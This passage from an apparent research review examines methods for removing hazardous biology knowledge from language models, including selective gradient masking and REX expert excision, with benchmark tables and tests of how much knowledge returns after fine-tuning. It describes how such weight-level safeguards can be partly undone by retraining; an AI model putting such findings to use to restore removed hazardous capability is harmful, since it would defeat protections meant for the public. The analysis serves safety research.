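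| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, masking did as well as the strictest filter, close to the best result that a safeguard in the weights can achieve. But the masked model was also worse at other subjects, and a weaker model may simply learn more slowly. It matched an ordinary model trained with 5% less computing power on general knowledge, and one trained with 38% less on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match the masked model's general ability. This time, the masked model relearned biology faster at first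 than the model with the milder filter, but took about the same time overall. They infer that some of the biology was easy to recover but a substantial part was not.

These models are far too small to answer WMDP questions, so the results show how well a model predicts biology text, not what it could help someone do. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. One of its experiments covers virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Across model sizes, its results closely match those of data filtering.

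A developer might also want to keep the complete model for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The standard version of selective gradient masking is poorly suited to this, because even the complete model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing power. With looser masking and a larger removable part, the complete model matched an ordinary model trained with 30% less computing power, and deleting the removable part still reduced its biology to the level of one trained with 88% less. The standard version therefore seems to confine biology knowledge partly by making it hard to learn.

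One variant of the method bears on whether such knowledge would stay in MLP layers if attention were free to learn it. Shilov and colleagues masked only the first weight matrix of each MLP layer and let dangerous text update all the attention weights. At the same level of general ability, this removed less biology knowledge than full masking or either data filter. Some of that knowledge may have been stored in attention, or it may have been stored in the second MLP matrix, which dangerous text could also update. Another variant, which let dangerous text update only the output matrices of attention and the MLP layers, also performed worse than full masking.

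### Moving knowledge into new experts

Filtering and gradient routing both require a developer to pretrain a model from the beginning. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, presented a method for models that already exist. REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts) applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel MLPs. It has six steps:

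1. *Add experts.* For each expert i, count how often the router chooses it on hazardous text and on general text, and take the difference Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general). In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest differences. Weaken the originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. *Mask gradients.* Let hazardous text update only the new experts and general text update only the original ones. Make the new experts unavailable on general text, so that the model learns to do without them. Keep attention and all other shared parts fixed.
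3. *Train the router.* At the same time, penalize it for sending too little hazardous text to the new experts or too much general text.
4. *Excise the new experts.* Delete them, along with the router weights that select them.
5. *Clean up.* Apply RMU to the remaining MLPs in three early layers.
6. *Fine-tune and excise again.* Put the new experts back, train the whole model to follow instructions, then delete them before release.

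The router's penalty for hazardous text in the Qwen3.5 experiments was

6 × max(0, 0.75 − z)

where z is the new experts' average share of the routing weight. A share of 50% costs 1.5, and a share of 75% or more costs nothing. A similar penalty applies if the share on general text exceeds 2%, and another keeps the new experts out of the top eight there.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, three models with 26 to 35 billion parameters or a similar design. After steps 1 to 3, the new experts received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on hazardous biology text. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores at each stage.

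| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| After steps 1–3, with the new experts | 81.8% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| After excision (step 4) | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| After RMU cleanup (step 5) | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Same RMU cleanup on the original model | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |

The final scores are low, and most general knowledge survives. In Qwen3.5, MMLU accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9% on biology and health subjects, but only from 81.7% to 79.0% on all other subjects.

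However, deleting the experts caused less of the drop than the cleanup did in all three models. In Intern-S2, deletion lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, removing 15.1 of the 54.4 points above chance. Much of the knowledge was therefore still available without the new experts, either in the original experts or in attention and the other parts that REX had kept fixed. The cleanup then removed 34.7 points. In Gemma 4, deletion removed 6.0 points and the cleanup 36.6. The cleanup used RMU, which makes knowledge hard to reach but tends not to erase it.

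When Jin and colleagues put the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. They conclude that these experts store the hazardous knowledge. The experts may well hold much of it, but the same model had scored 62.9% without them before the cleanup. Restoring them could also let hazardous text bypass the MLPs that RMU had scrambled, so that later layers receive a normal input and can use their own knowledge again.

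They also checked whether the choice of experts mattered. Removing random original experts from Intern-S2 left its score at 78.9% on average, compared with 64.3% after removing the same number of new ones. This rules out general damage from losing that many experts as the explanation for the lower score. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because the router had learned to send most hazardous text to the new experts, and random ones handle much less of it. A harder comparison would remove original experts that handle as much of this text as the new ones.

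### Whether the removal lasts

In their main test of durability, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science portions of the data. REX ended with far lower WMDP-Bio scores than RMU and the other unlearning methods they compared. But REX went through step 6, so its new experts were present during fine-tuning and removed only afterward. The router could send anything related to biology to those experts, and removing them also removed the changes that fine-tuning had made to them.

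Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. In one of the paper's controls, which is much closer to this situation, the researchers fine-tuned the model after excision and cleanup without putting the experts back.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| REX, experts present during fine-tuning | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |
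| REX, experts already gone | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |

Without the experts, the score in Qwen3.5 rose by 30.6 points with REX, almost as much as the 34.2 points with RMU. Even in Intern-S2, where the experts were present, the score with REX rose by 25.4 points. The main result of 42.8% therefore describes what a developer can achieve before release, and is little guide to how well the model would withstand further training by others.

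REX still did better than rival methods in the harder test. With the experts already removed, its final biology scores were 5 to 13 points lower than those of the best rival for each model. Its cybersecurity scores were about 36% in all three models, which was 4.7 points lower than the best rival in Qwen3.5 and 4.2 points lower in Intern-S2, but no lower in Gemma 4.

The scores in the last row suggest that ordinary fine-tuning undid the RMU cleanup almost exactly in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, but didn't undo the effect of deleting the experts. The two models scored 62.9% and 64.3% after excision alone, and 63.0% and 64.6% after the cleanup and fine-tuning. Gemma 4 didn't follow this pattern and ended well below its score after excision. Deleting parameters may therefore give durable protection, but only for knowledge that a model can't access without them.

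In these experiments, Jin and colleagues did not retrain a REX model on hazardous text, as a determined attacker would and as O'Brien and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues did with their own models. They also did not retrain the exact model they propose to release, which has been through step 6. They could easily run both tests with the hazardous biology collection they already used. So far, the evidence supports REX as a way to limit what returns during ordinary fine-tuning, but not as a defense against deliberate attack.

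### Putting knowledge in experts and finding it there

Deleting MLP experts in REX removes some harmful knowledge, but this does not show that the knowledge was originally in the MLP layers. Jin and colleagues chose the experts as the destination and kept attention fixed during training, so their method could not have moved the knowledge into attention. Selective gradient masking has the same limitation. Shilov and colleagues picked one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each block before the model had learned anything, and training allowed biology knowledge to go only there.

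The Qwen3.5 biology experiment comes closest to a finding about where models naturally store knowledge, because the learning rate for the new experts was zero during steps 2 and 3. They remained copies of existing experts with a little noise added, so any knowledge of dangerous biology in them came from the originals. Deleting the new experts lowered the score by 18.9 points, so some existing experts probably help the model answer the biology questions.

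Even there, the training had changed the rest of the model. Jin and colleagues had halved the strength of the experts they copied, trained the other experts on general text, and trained the router to rely on the copies for biology. To find out where pretraining had put the knowledge, they would need to delete the same eight experts per layer from the untouched model and compare the effect with deleting other experts that are equally active on biology text. They would also need to remove attention heads in the same way. A developer who wants dangerous knowledge to be removable doesn't need these experiments, because training can create a store of it in a convenient place.
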